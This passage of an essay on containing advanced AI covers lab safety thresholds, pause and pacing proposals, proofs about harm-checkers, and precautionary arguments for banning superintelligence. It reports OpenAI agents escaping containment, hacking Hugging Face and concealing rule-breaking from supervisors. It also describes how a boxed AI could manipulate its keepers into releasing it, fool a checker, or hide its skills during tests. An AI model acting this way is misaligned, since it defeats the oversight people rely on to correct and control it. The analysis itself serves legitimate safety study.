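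Another threshold concerns the automation of AI research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly included automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if developers normally increased their effective computing power 9-fold in a year, the doubled rate would be about 81-fold. Anthropic meant the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it admits has been hard to define.

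The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of danger, "high" and "critical", for each of biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the high level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the critical level also needs them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. It also sets lower alert thresholds, meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. These alerts rely on the gradual-warning premise, since they work only if models do not jump from below the alert threshold to above the critical level between tests.

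Companies have found it difficult to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026), explaining a February rewrite of its policy, reported that its models passed most of the quick and easy biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the result was still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. That is a sensible way to handle doubt about a known danger, but it does not solve a larger problem for staged restriction, which requires people to learn from one step before they take the next.

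In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold for biology. Mowshowitz agreed in a review of the model, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. A test measures only the current model, so a pass does not show how much more capable the next one will be. Supporters of thresholds can reply that the company will test the next model too before releasing it. That is a fair reply when the danger comes from public use and testers can recognise the new ability. It is less reassuring about dangers that arise inside the company, where staff may already be using the model, or about abilities that no test was designed to find.

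### Dangers that are not on the list

A threshold guards against a specific failure, since someone has to name the danger before anyone can test for it. The companies know this, and each has some way of adding new dangers to its list.

Anthropic describes its policy as an attempt to deal with risks "not present at the time the policy is written". At first it left the higher safety levels largely undefined, hoping to define them later. In 2024, it also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because these "may miss emerging risks", and began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Since February 2026, the company has had to publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess. The report must cover the dangers named in the policy and may cover others. Outsiders can therefore criticise the choice,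 which is useful if they have thought of a risk the company has not.

In the August report, Anthropic goes further and claims that severe and pervasive misalignment that its staff have failed to detect is "very unlikely". It bases this partly on experience with its earlier models, and partly on what happened when researchers deliberately designed training processes to produce misaligned ones. Such misalignment would be a hidden instance of a type of problem people have already described, like an undiscovered error in a large computer program. For dangers of a type nobody has described, Anthropic separately claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient". Experience with earlier models is also useful evidence only if the new ones resemble them, so it depends on the premise of gradual change that it might be expected to support.

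OpenAI's 2025 framework has a second list, called "research categories", of dangers that OpenAI wants to study but does not yet consider ready for thresholds. They include a model's ability to copy itself without permission and its ability to hide its skills during tests. To move onto the main list, a risk must be plausible, severe and measurable, among other conditions. These conditions are reasonable for a rule that staff have to apply, but they exclude any danger that nobody can yet measure, however severe.

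Google DeepMind builds its list of capability thresholds by working out how a model could cause severe harm and then finding the minimum ability each path would require. The company expects the framework to change as its understanding improves. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Such lists grow when somebody describes a danger and the company later writes a threshold for it. This is quick enough if the danger is still mild when somebody describes it.

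Safeguards triggered by a test for one danger sometimes protect against others too. Anthropic may tighten the security of a model's weights because of the risk of biological weapons, and the same measures would also hinder a thief who wanted the model for a purpose nobody has imagined. This added protection is in place only if the listed danger appears before the unforeseen one.

### The promise to pause

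Much of the force of the original threshold policies came from what the company would do if its safeguards were not ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, reports that in 2023 Anthropic committed to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level.

Anthropic gave up this unconditional promise in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Some of the promise's requirements were also beyond any one company. The research institute RAND had described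 a security standard that could stop the most capable state hackers, and judged it "currently not possible".

Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. If competitors are close behind and careless, neither promise applies. In April, the company added that it might pause in other cases too, and its current policy says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Whether to pause is now mostly a matter of judgement. This helps with unknown problems because managers can respond to a danger that no threshold describes, but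 they can also decide that the danger does not justify a pause.

In 2025, OpenAI said it would "halt further development" at its critical threshold until strong safeguards were in place. In the summer of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, the company treated a model called Astra as having reached that threshold, locked it down and took some extra precautions. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the leaders of AI companies to demand that they keep such promises and pause, but Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI was not interested in an extended pause and still intended to release Astra soon.

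### Proposals to pace the whole field

Because individual companies were reluctant to pause alone, much of the discussion in 2026 turned to slowing all of them together. On June 4, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report warning that AI systems might be able to design and train their successors within two years. It called on the major laboratories to slow or pause their most advanced research. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier. The timing is a reason to examine Anthropic's motives, but it doesn't affect whether the warning was correct.

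In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate pause. Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car, at least until the driver can turn the engine off.

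The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, explains how automating AI research could undermine a staged approach. Until now, people have worked slowly enough to leave several months between models, which gave researchers and the public time to discover what each one did. If AI takes over the whole research process, Hammond expects at least one improvement a day of the size that used to take three to six months. People could not run a laboratory trial between steps, or even read the results of many ordinary tests, so the steps would no longer give a usable warning even if they were no larger than before.

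The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies how AI might develop, has proposed the longest slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports its plan to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies disclose more, and spreading power among more companies and countries. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, its researchers suggest how the US government could begin:

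- It could order a temporary stop to improvements in the most advanced models, for example by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- It could instead reserve perhaps 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish, which would leave 5 percent for making models more capable.
- It could allow companies to use AI in AI research only if the model finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
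- Eventually, it could set a maximum level of risk and have independent assessors estimate whether each company stays below it.

The rule about older models closely matches the argument for stages. The public would probably use each model before it helped to build its successor, so people would have several months to discover its faults before those faults could affect the next generation. The risk limit could in principle cover dangers that no one has listed, since assessors can leave room for surprises in their estimates, but those estimates would be very uncertain. In the project's illustration, a full-speed race brings a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over, and even a good regime of risk limits reduces this only to about 40 percent. Each of three companies would then run a risk of roughly 1 percent a month. The US aviation regulator, by comparison, allows at most a one-in-a-billion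 chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic moved from proposals to action on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that companies had to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company also paused the general release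 of new frontier models so that protective measures could catch up.

The announcement included a small experiment in staging. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. The delay falls between creating a model and using it to create the next one, which is the point Hammond worries about.

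No threshold triggered the six-week delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of the essay in which Amodei says that the delay did not follow any incident and that the company simply wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had. One reader of the post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later phases of training anyway. Outsiders could not easily check this, but Amodei's broader plan would help by placing independent evaluators inside each company with much the same access as employees.

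Several forecasters have estimated how long these measures would delay the most capable AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

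| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (median) | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before each model is used in AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
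| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

A six-week delay gains so little time in this model because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The waiting periods gain more time because they apply to each new AI model, but researchers can still use the previous one, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates broadly agree, but this is weak confirmation because they come from the same project's modelling and would share its mistakes.

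The small numbers are a serious problem if the purpose is to postpone dangerous AI, but less of one for Anthropic's stated purpose of improving its security and alignment before the next training run. Six weeks of that work may be worthwhile even if dangerous AI arrives only two days later than it otherwise would. To guard against unknown problems, however, researchers need time with a model close to the dangerous level, and neither the six weeks nor the 14 days gives them much. Even the longer waits fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

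The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the whole approach inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that if loss of control were six generations of models away, and nothing else advanced during the waits, waiting 14 days per generation would delay it by 84 days. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, travelling at 90 kilometres an hour, who offers to slow to 85 when the only safe course is to stop. The comparison captures the main disagreement well. Slowing down helps only if the driver can see the edge in time to stop. Supporters of stages believe they will see the danger in time, while Häggström doesn't think anyone should bet on it.

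### Competitors who do not pause

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Anthropic gives this as its main reason for abandoning the unconditional pause. It argues that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Amodei writes that leads are short, with American companies rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

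One answer is a conditional promise, in which a company agrees to stop if its rivals do. Such promises work only if each company can see what the others are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions have been met. Government rules would put all domestic companies under the same limits. They would not bind Chinese companies, but the AI Futures Project argues that they would slow them indirectly. Chinese companies learn from American models and might steal them, so limits on American models would leave them less capable ones to copy. This is plausible while Chinese developers are behind. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and therefore wants an international agreement.

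Other critics deny that competition excuses anyone. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Irving thinks the danger is so great that stopping is rational even for one company, and that its example would make it easier for others to stop. Häggström holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay doing so. Mowshowitz did not agree with Irving that the danger was already that great, but was much less sure of this than two weeks before.

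These arguments depend partly on how likely disaster is. If a careful leader would probably succeed and a careless one would probably fail, staying in front could save more lives than stopping. If both would probably fail, the leader gains nothing by staying in front. Staged restriction is meant to help people find out which is true, but competition weakens it by pushing companies to take the next step before they know.

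### Capability that jumps when a pause ends

A pause may also make the next increase in capability larger. While training stops, chip factories keep running and researchers keep having ideas. When the pause ends, a company could use the accumulated chips and ideas in one training run and produce a model far more capable than the last. People would have gained time at one level but skipped the levels above it, where warnings might have appeared. The AI Futures Project sees a version of this problem in its own proposal for a temporary stop, since companies might produce and store training data beforehand, and human engineers would keep making models more efficient.

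Supporters can reply that this objection applies to a sudden restart, not to restriction itself. A government could limit the size of each step as well as its date by requiring a company that resumes training to begin with a modest increase and test the result. Continuous limits avoid the restart. If companies may use only 5 percent of their computing power to make models more capable, progress slows but does not stop, and fewer delayed advances build up to arrive all at once. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a constant percentage adds most of the extra time at fairly low levels of capability, where people need it least.

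Limiting the size of a step requires a good way to measure it. Regulators can count chips and computing time, but a new algorithm may make the same chips much more productive, and companies have an incentive to make their models look weaker in tests than they are. The project's researchers think that auditors could usually detect such deception. An unexpected improvement in algorithms is harder to account for, because the developers themselves may learn how large it is only after training the model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's October roadmap, rules against deploying dangerous models may need to be accompanied by a separate framework for the pace of development.

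## The case for not building what cannot be contained

Boxing and staged restriction depend on people still being in charge after something goes wrong. The most pessimistic writers on AI do not expect this to hold for superintelligence, and conclude that the only precaution left is not to build it.

The argument against building such a system depends on both that no barrier would hold it and that the harm would be permanent. If people could recover from a containment failure, they could repair the damage and build a better barrier. They could also study the system behind a reliable barrier, even if they could not recover from its escape.

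### Options the keepers cannot imagine

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot say precisely what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on who is judging it and where it can act. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice on the board, but easily containable in the wider world, where the novice knows it will not reach out and knock over the pieces.

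Anyone who could predict every move of a chess program could play as well as the program by making those moves, so a weaker player can't predict a stronger one in detail. But an agent can also surprise the people overseeing it without being cleverer than they are, simply by searching among possibilities that people rarely consider.

Yudkowsky also describes a stronger form, in which the agent knows facts that its keepers don't. Someone in the 11th century would understand a plan to cool a house by running river water over its surfaces. But they could look at a sketch of an air conditioner and not see why it would work, because it relies on physics that nobody knew then. Keepers facing such an agent would have an incomplete list of escape routes, and would not recognise a missing route even if they were shown it. This is an unknown problem in the strictest sense, and the keepers probably could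 not remove it by thinking more carefully.

The argument shows that keepers can't rule out an option they haven't imagined, but not that such an option exists. Superior intelligence helps only where there is a better option to find. Even a perfect player can only draw at tic-tac-toe against a person who knows the basic strategy, because the game is small enough to search completely. The best chess program cannot win with a bare king, however many moves it foresees.

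Yudkowsky answers that every game runs on a computer in the real world, which is far more complicated than any game. A tic-tac-toe program that could turn its own transistors into a radio might reach the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. Containment therefore depends on whether a builder can make an AI's situation as simple as tic-tac-toe. Thick walls and cut cables help because physics limits what can cross them, but it is harder to limit how the AI's answers affect the people who read them.

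### The leakproof box

The philosopher David Chalmers considers a nearly ideal way to contain an AI, which is to put it in a simulated world inside a computer. The AI could act freely there while people watched from outside, and the laws of the simulation would let nothing leak out. Chalmers argues that such a system is either impossible or pointless. Like an oracle, the AI is useless if it affects nobody, and even watching it lets information out of the simulation.

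That information matters because people also decide whether to release the AI, and it might manipulate them without talking to them. If it had read human texts, it could work out how people think and then behave in its simulated world in whatever way would lead the people watching to release it.

So the builders would have to stop information getting in as well as out. Chalmers thinks even this would fail against a superintelligence, which could find hints about its makers in the design of its world. Today's developers do not come close to meeting this condition, because they train their models on an enormous body of human writing. Even inside a simulated world, such a model would already know a great deal about the people confining it.

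Chalmers thinks that a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed, but that a simulated world could hold earlier, weaker systems long enough for people to study them, and would almost certainly be safer than giving those systems bodies. This is close to the case for temporary boxing, and he does not conclude that nobody should build AI. Anyone who argues from his view to a ban must also show that people could not stop in time, or could not learn enough from the weaker systems.

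### A proof about harm-checkers

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) tries to prove mathematically that containment is impossible. It considers a checker that reads any program and its input, decides whether running the program would harm people, and blocks it if so. The paper shows that no such checker can always be right.

Their proof relies on a result that Alan Turing published in the 1930s. Turing showed that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a predictor existed, somebody could write a program that asked it for a prediction about itself and then did the opposite, so the predictor would be wrong. This is called the halting problem. The step from halting to harm is short:

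1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I*, cut off from the outside world, and then, if *T* ever stops, carries out an action that harms people.
3. The new program does harm if *T* stops, and does none if *T* runs forever.
4. A perfect harm-checker, applied to the new program, would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. It could do this for every *T* and *I*, which Turing proved to be impossible.

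Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program a computer can run and would take the state of the whole world as its input. They conclude that no single method can solve the containment problem in every case.

The proof is correct, but it shows much less than its title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, for example, is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

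One of the paper's examples now supports this reply. To show how hard such questions are, Alfonseca and colleagues describe "busy beavers", tiny programs that do as much as possible before stopping. No general method can identify them, and when they wrote, nobody had settled the case of programs with five internal states, where the record-holder runs for 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online group of amateurs and professionals settled that case with a computer-checked proof, even though the general problem remains unsolvable.

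CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run arbitrary programs, since its makers could design it not to. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program too, and nobody infers from this that people are completely unpredictable.

The paper's definition of containment matters even more. A machine counts as containable only if some strategy blocks it whenever it would do harm and allows it to act in every other case, but safety requires only the blocking. A checker that ran only the programs it could prove harmless would never let a harmful one through. The theorem implies that it would also refuse some harmless programs, which would be annoying in a phone but might be acceptable in exchange for safety from a superintelligence. The theorem applies even less to a sealed room, which blocks a channel without predicting anything.

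The journal version made a slightly more modest claim. The 2016 abstract called containment impossible in principle, while Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) said this of "total containment" and added that approximate checkers might have an arbitrarily small error rate. A small error rate is less reassuring if a superintelligence chooses which programs to submit, because it could look for the rare ones that the checker gets wrong. But this worry comes from the machine's ability and aims, not from the theorem, which applies equally to ordinary software such as a spreadsheet. Yampolskiy treats cognitive uncontainability as another name for the unpredictability of AI, and he lists Rice's theorem, the more general result behind this theorem, among the related impossibility results. The two ideas are quite different, because Rice's theorem holds no matter how intelligent machines are.

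Unknown problems are a more serious obstacle to the cautious checker. To prove that a program is harmless, someone must first define harm exactly. The theorem represents harm as a single operation, "HarmHumans", that the checker has to look for, but real harms have no such label. Engineers can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but to prove that a chemical design will not damage the ozone layer, someone would have had to think of the ozone layer.

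### The first critical try

The argument so far gives reasons to expect that a superintelligence could escape, but does not make it certain. Most technologies fail at first and people fix them. Yudkowsky thinks AI is different mainly because people must succeed on what he calls the first critical try, the first time they run an AI that could kill everyone if it tried. A reader of his work defines a try as critical if making it is likely to prevent any further attempts. By this definition, an approaching asteroid usually presents a deadline rather than a critical try, since people might have time to launch a second mission if the first failed.

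Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) gives an example from spaceflight. The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. NASA's engineers had foreseen the need for repairs and could send it new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update meant to improve the battery's charging, but it accidentally overwrote the data the lander used to point its antenna. They never heard from the lander again and could not correct the error.

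Critics say this framing neglects what people can learn beforehand. A discussion of the essay, also titled *Irretrievability*, collects several such objections to Yudkowsky's earlier writing. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects people to learn a lot about alignment "from experiments and trial and error". Sam Marks, another researcher, suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they can do it competently, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that people can still learn from failures that don't end in extinction.

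Yudkowsky does not deny any of this, and wrote in a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. His defenders say the question is whether people will learn enough. If Alice asks someone whether the two of them will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, one reader writes, replying that selling paintings brings in money does not answer her question. The French learned a great deal about German invasions from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, but in 1940 the Germans went around it, and France fell before it could apply the new lesson.

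The attack by OpenAI's agents that alarmed Amodei partly supports each side. The agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. As Marks expected, deception appeared while it was still clumsy enough to discover, and everyone survived. But containment failed against agents far short of superintelligence, which counts against plans to study more capable ones under similar containment.

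The disagreement is about how well lessons transfer from systems that cannot kill everyone to the first one that can. Yudkowsky thinks they transfer badly, because the most important difficulties appear only when the AI could win. Another reader of the essay hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could reveal a plan before the AI carries it out and so turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. The two historical examples show only that a problem can remain deadly after people have learned a great deal about it, not how much of what they learn will transfer with AI.

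Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives their central prediction as loss of control by default. The book limits this prediction to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in a reader's review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: another semi-outsider review*), so they do not claim that safe superintelligence is impossible forever. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review, observes that roughly the first two thirds of the book repeats a story its supporters worked out mostly between 2005 and 2008, before much of what is now known about AI was discovered. An old argument may still be correct, but its supporters have to explain what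 the AI systems built since then have and have not confirmed.

### Ruin and repeated risk

Even someone who thinks the first try would probably succeed may have reason to refuse it. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that ordinary risk management is the wrong method when a loss could be total, since a gambler who has lost everything, unlike one who has lost half, can't keep playing to win it back. They would apply the strong form of the precautionary principle only to harms that could spread through a whole system and never be undone. For everything else, they would weigh costs and benefits as usual.

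Their approach suits unknown problems because it does not require anyone to describe the harm. They think analysts can judge whether a danger could become global from how widely its effects would spread, "without determining the specifics". An accident at an isolated plant stays local whatever causes it, but an organism that breeds everywhere, or presumably a program that can copy itself across the internet, could spread a harm nobody had foreseen. Waiting for evidence would be a mistake in such cases, because it would arrive only after the ruin had happened.

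One of two reasons Taleb and colleagues give for refusing such risks altogether is that the harm is effectively infinite, so any chance of it, however small, outweighs every finite benefit. This argument fails if refusing also carries some chance of extinction, because both choices then have infinite expected harm and comparing them gives no reason to prefer either.

Their better reason is that small risks of ruin accumulate when repeated. Someone who takes such a risk and survives will find it just as reasonable to take it again, and a person who keeps doing so is eventually ruined. If each trial has a 1 percent chance of ruin, the chance of ruin within 100 trials is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100).

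This calculation assumes that the risk stays the same. If people learn from each trial, it may fall. Suppose that it starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth after every trial, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent, and so on. The risks of all the trials, however many there are, then add up to no more than 10 percent, and the total chance of ruin stays near 9.5 percent. For a small starting risk *p* that falls by a fraction *f* each time, a good approximation is

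total chance of ruin ≈ 1 − *e*^(−*p*/*f*)

The result depends on the starting risk as much as on the rate of learning:

| Risk per trial | After 10 trials | After 100 trials | After 1,000 trials | With no limit on trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% | Certain |
| 1% at first, falling by a tenth each time | 6.3% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% at first, falling by a tenth each time | 49% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
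| 1% divided by the number of the trial | 2.9% | 5.1% | 7.2% | Certain |

The last row shows that a falling risk is not always enough to prevent ruin. The risk is 0.5 percent on the second trial and 0.01 percent on the hundredth, yet ruin is still certain eventually because the risks add up without limit. This certainty has little practical meaning, since the chance of ruin would not reach 50 percent until after more trials than there are grains of sand on Earth. When Taleb and colleagues say that repeated risk leads to ruin with probability 1, the important question is how soon ruin is likely to happen.

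The argument from ruin supports stopping unless the risk starts low and falls fast. People disagree about whether it will, so the argument alone does not settle whether to stop. Some expect people to learn from each generation of AI how to make the next one safer. But each generation is also more capable, so the risk could rise even while people are learning. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first critical try would almost certainly be fatal, so they consider the rate of learning afterwards irrelevant.

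Nobody has a good way to measure the starting risk. *The Problem*, an essay by MIRI, quotes two estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists who developed the methods behind current AI. Hinton said a reasonable figure for the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years might be 10 percent, and in April 2024 he put the existential threat at more than 50 percent. When one expert's estimates differ this much, we can calculate what would follow from a given level of risk, but not the level itself.

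### Imaginary ruin and the risks of refusing

A common objection is that anyone can invent a ruinous outcome for any activity, such as a new vaccine sterilising everyone or a radio broadcast attracting hostile aliens. If the mere possibility of ruin were enough to forbid an activity, nobody could do anything.

Taleb and colleagues answer that most activities cannot cause global ruin. A person who crosses the road carelessly may die, but the mistake does not spread, and other people may learn from it. A monster in Loch Ness could harm only those who went there. They exclude vaccination for the same reason, and regard harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited. They also reject the fear that scratching one's nose might set off a chain of events that ends life, because nature has survived trillions of such small disturbances.

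Taleb and colleagues' test excludes many imaginary dangers, but how much it forbids depends on who applies it. They concluded that genetically modified crops fall "squarely" under the precautionary principle and called for severe limits on them. Farmers have grown these crops over huge areas for about three decades without a global disaster. Taleb and colleagues would reject this as evidence, since surviving several rounds of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe. They are right that survival can't prove the risk is zero, but a long record of it is evidence against a high annual risk. If no amount of good experience can relax a rule, the rule will eventually forbid some safe things.

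The philosopher Rupert Read, one of Taleb's co-authors, offers a different defence in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*. Read thinks precaution requires a real possibility of disaster, not just a logical one. He argues that people take many things for granted in any inquiry and need not reopen them for every strange threat. Once a danger is real, he thinks knowing less about it makes caution more urgent, because the worst case could be worse than anyone supposes. On this view, unreliable climate models are a reason to cut emissions sooner.

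This reasoning fits AI imperfectly. Read applies it to choices with a relatively small benefit and an open-ended possible harm. Supporters of superintelligence expect it to cure diseases and end poverty, so they would call the benefit open-ended too. If so, ignorance widens the range of outcomes in both directions. To justify not building it, one must add that extinction is permanent, while a delayed benefit can still arrive later.

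Refusing to build advanced AI has dangers too. A civilisation without it might die from a pandemic or an asteroid that AI could have stopped. Deutsch goes further and holds that lack of knowledge is what destroys civilisations. Critics call precaution "the Paralyzing Principle" because it seems to forbid both acting and not acting. In reply, Read argues that people have to judge what is cautious on balance. For example, staying at home forever to avoid traffic would be reckless, because the lack of exercise would ruin one's health.

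Taleb and colleagues face a similar objection about engineered crops, that people may starve without them. They call this argument "deceitful" and compare it to urging poor people to escape poverty by playing Russian roulette. They also make the reasonable point that the world has safer ways to reduce hunger, such as using less American corn for fuel, and that vitamin supplements can replace engineered rice. The strength of their reply depends on how well these alternatives work. For AI, the corresponding question is whether people could deal with pandemics and asteroids using weaker, safer tools.

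Even a simple model makes a long delay in building superintelligence much easier to defend than a permanent refusal. Suppose that humanity runs a 0.1 percent risk of extinction every year without superintelligence, and that a safe superintelligence would remove this risk. Waiting ten years would then carry about a 1 percent risk of extinction. Waiting would be the better choice for survival if ten years of research lowered the extinction risk from superintelligence by more than about one percentage point. Never building it would carry a risk of about 9.5 percent over the first century, and the total would keep rising after that. Real risks would not be so constant, and economists have built fuller models of the trade-off.

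### The record of false alarms

If most warnings of disaster are mistaken, people should be slower to give up a useful technology because of one. In the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that the authorities had guarded against a danger that was not real. They judged only four to be clear cases of unnecessary regulation: swine flu in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and the crop disease Southern corn leaf blight. Most of the others were real risks, unsettled scientific questions, alarms that had led to no regulation, or choices between one risk and another.

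Hansen and Tickner studied a collection of complaints, not a representative sample of precautionary measures, so four out of 88 does not mean that precaution is wrong less than 5 percent of the time. Their review concerned ordinary hazards, and it shows mainly that critics of precaution had used bad examples. Precaution can still do harm, as the swine flu case shows. In 1976 American doctors vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some of those vaccinated developed a paralysing nerve disorder. Taleb and colleagues would distinguish adding a new intervention from refraining from a dangerous activity, which is what a ban on superintelligence would require.

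Predictions of the end of the world have a poor record. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, mentions Malthus's prediction of a population catastrophe and the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000. Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari adds that someone who is overconfident and inconsistent, and who repeatedly predicts doom, can still be right.

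This record deserves some weight, particularly against Yudkowsky's confidence in his forecasts. But it is biased, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of extinction. Some of the alarms may also have helped prevent the harm they predicted. Programmers spent years repairing old software before 2000, and it is hard to say how many failures their work prevented.

### From argument to ban

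MIRI argues in *The Problem* that the main way to avoid catastrophe is "to not build ASI at all" (ASI means artificial superintelligence). A company that refused alone would leave the work to others, so supporters of this view want laws and treaties. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely. Hinton and Bengio signed it, along with public figures such as the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence.

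That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a similar bill in the US Congress, but it has not become law. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders's office, described a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, proposes prison sentences of up to 20 years for people who break the rules and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and compares these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent other countries from building superintelligence.

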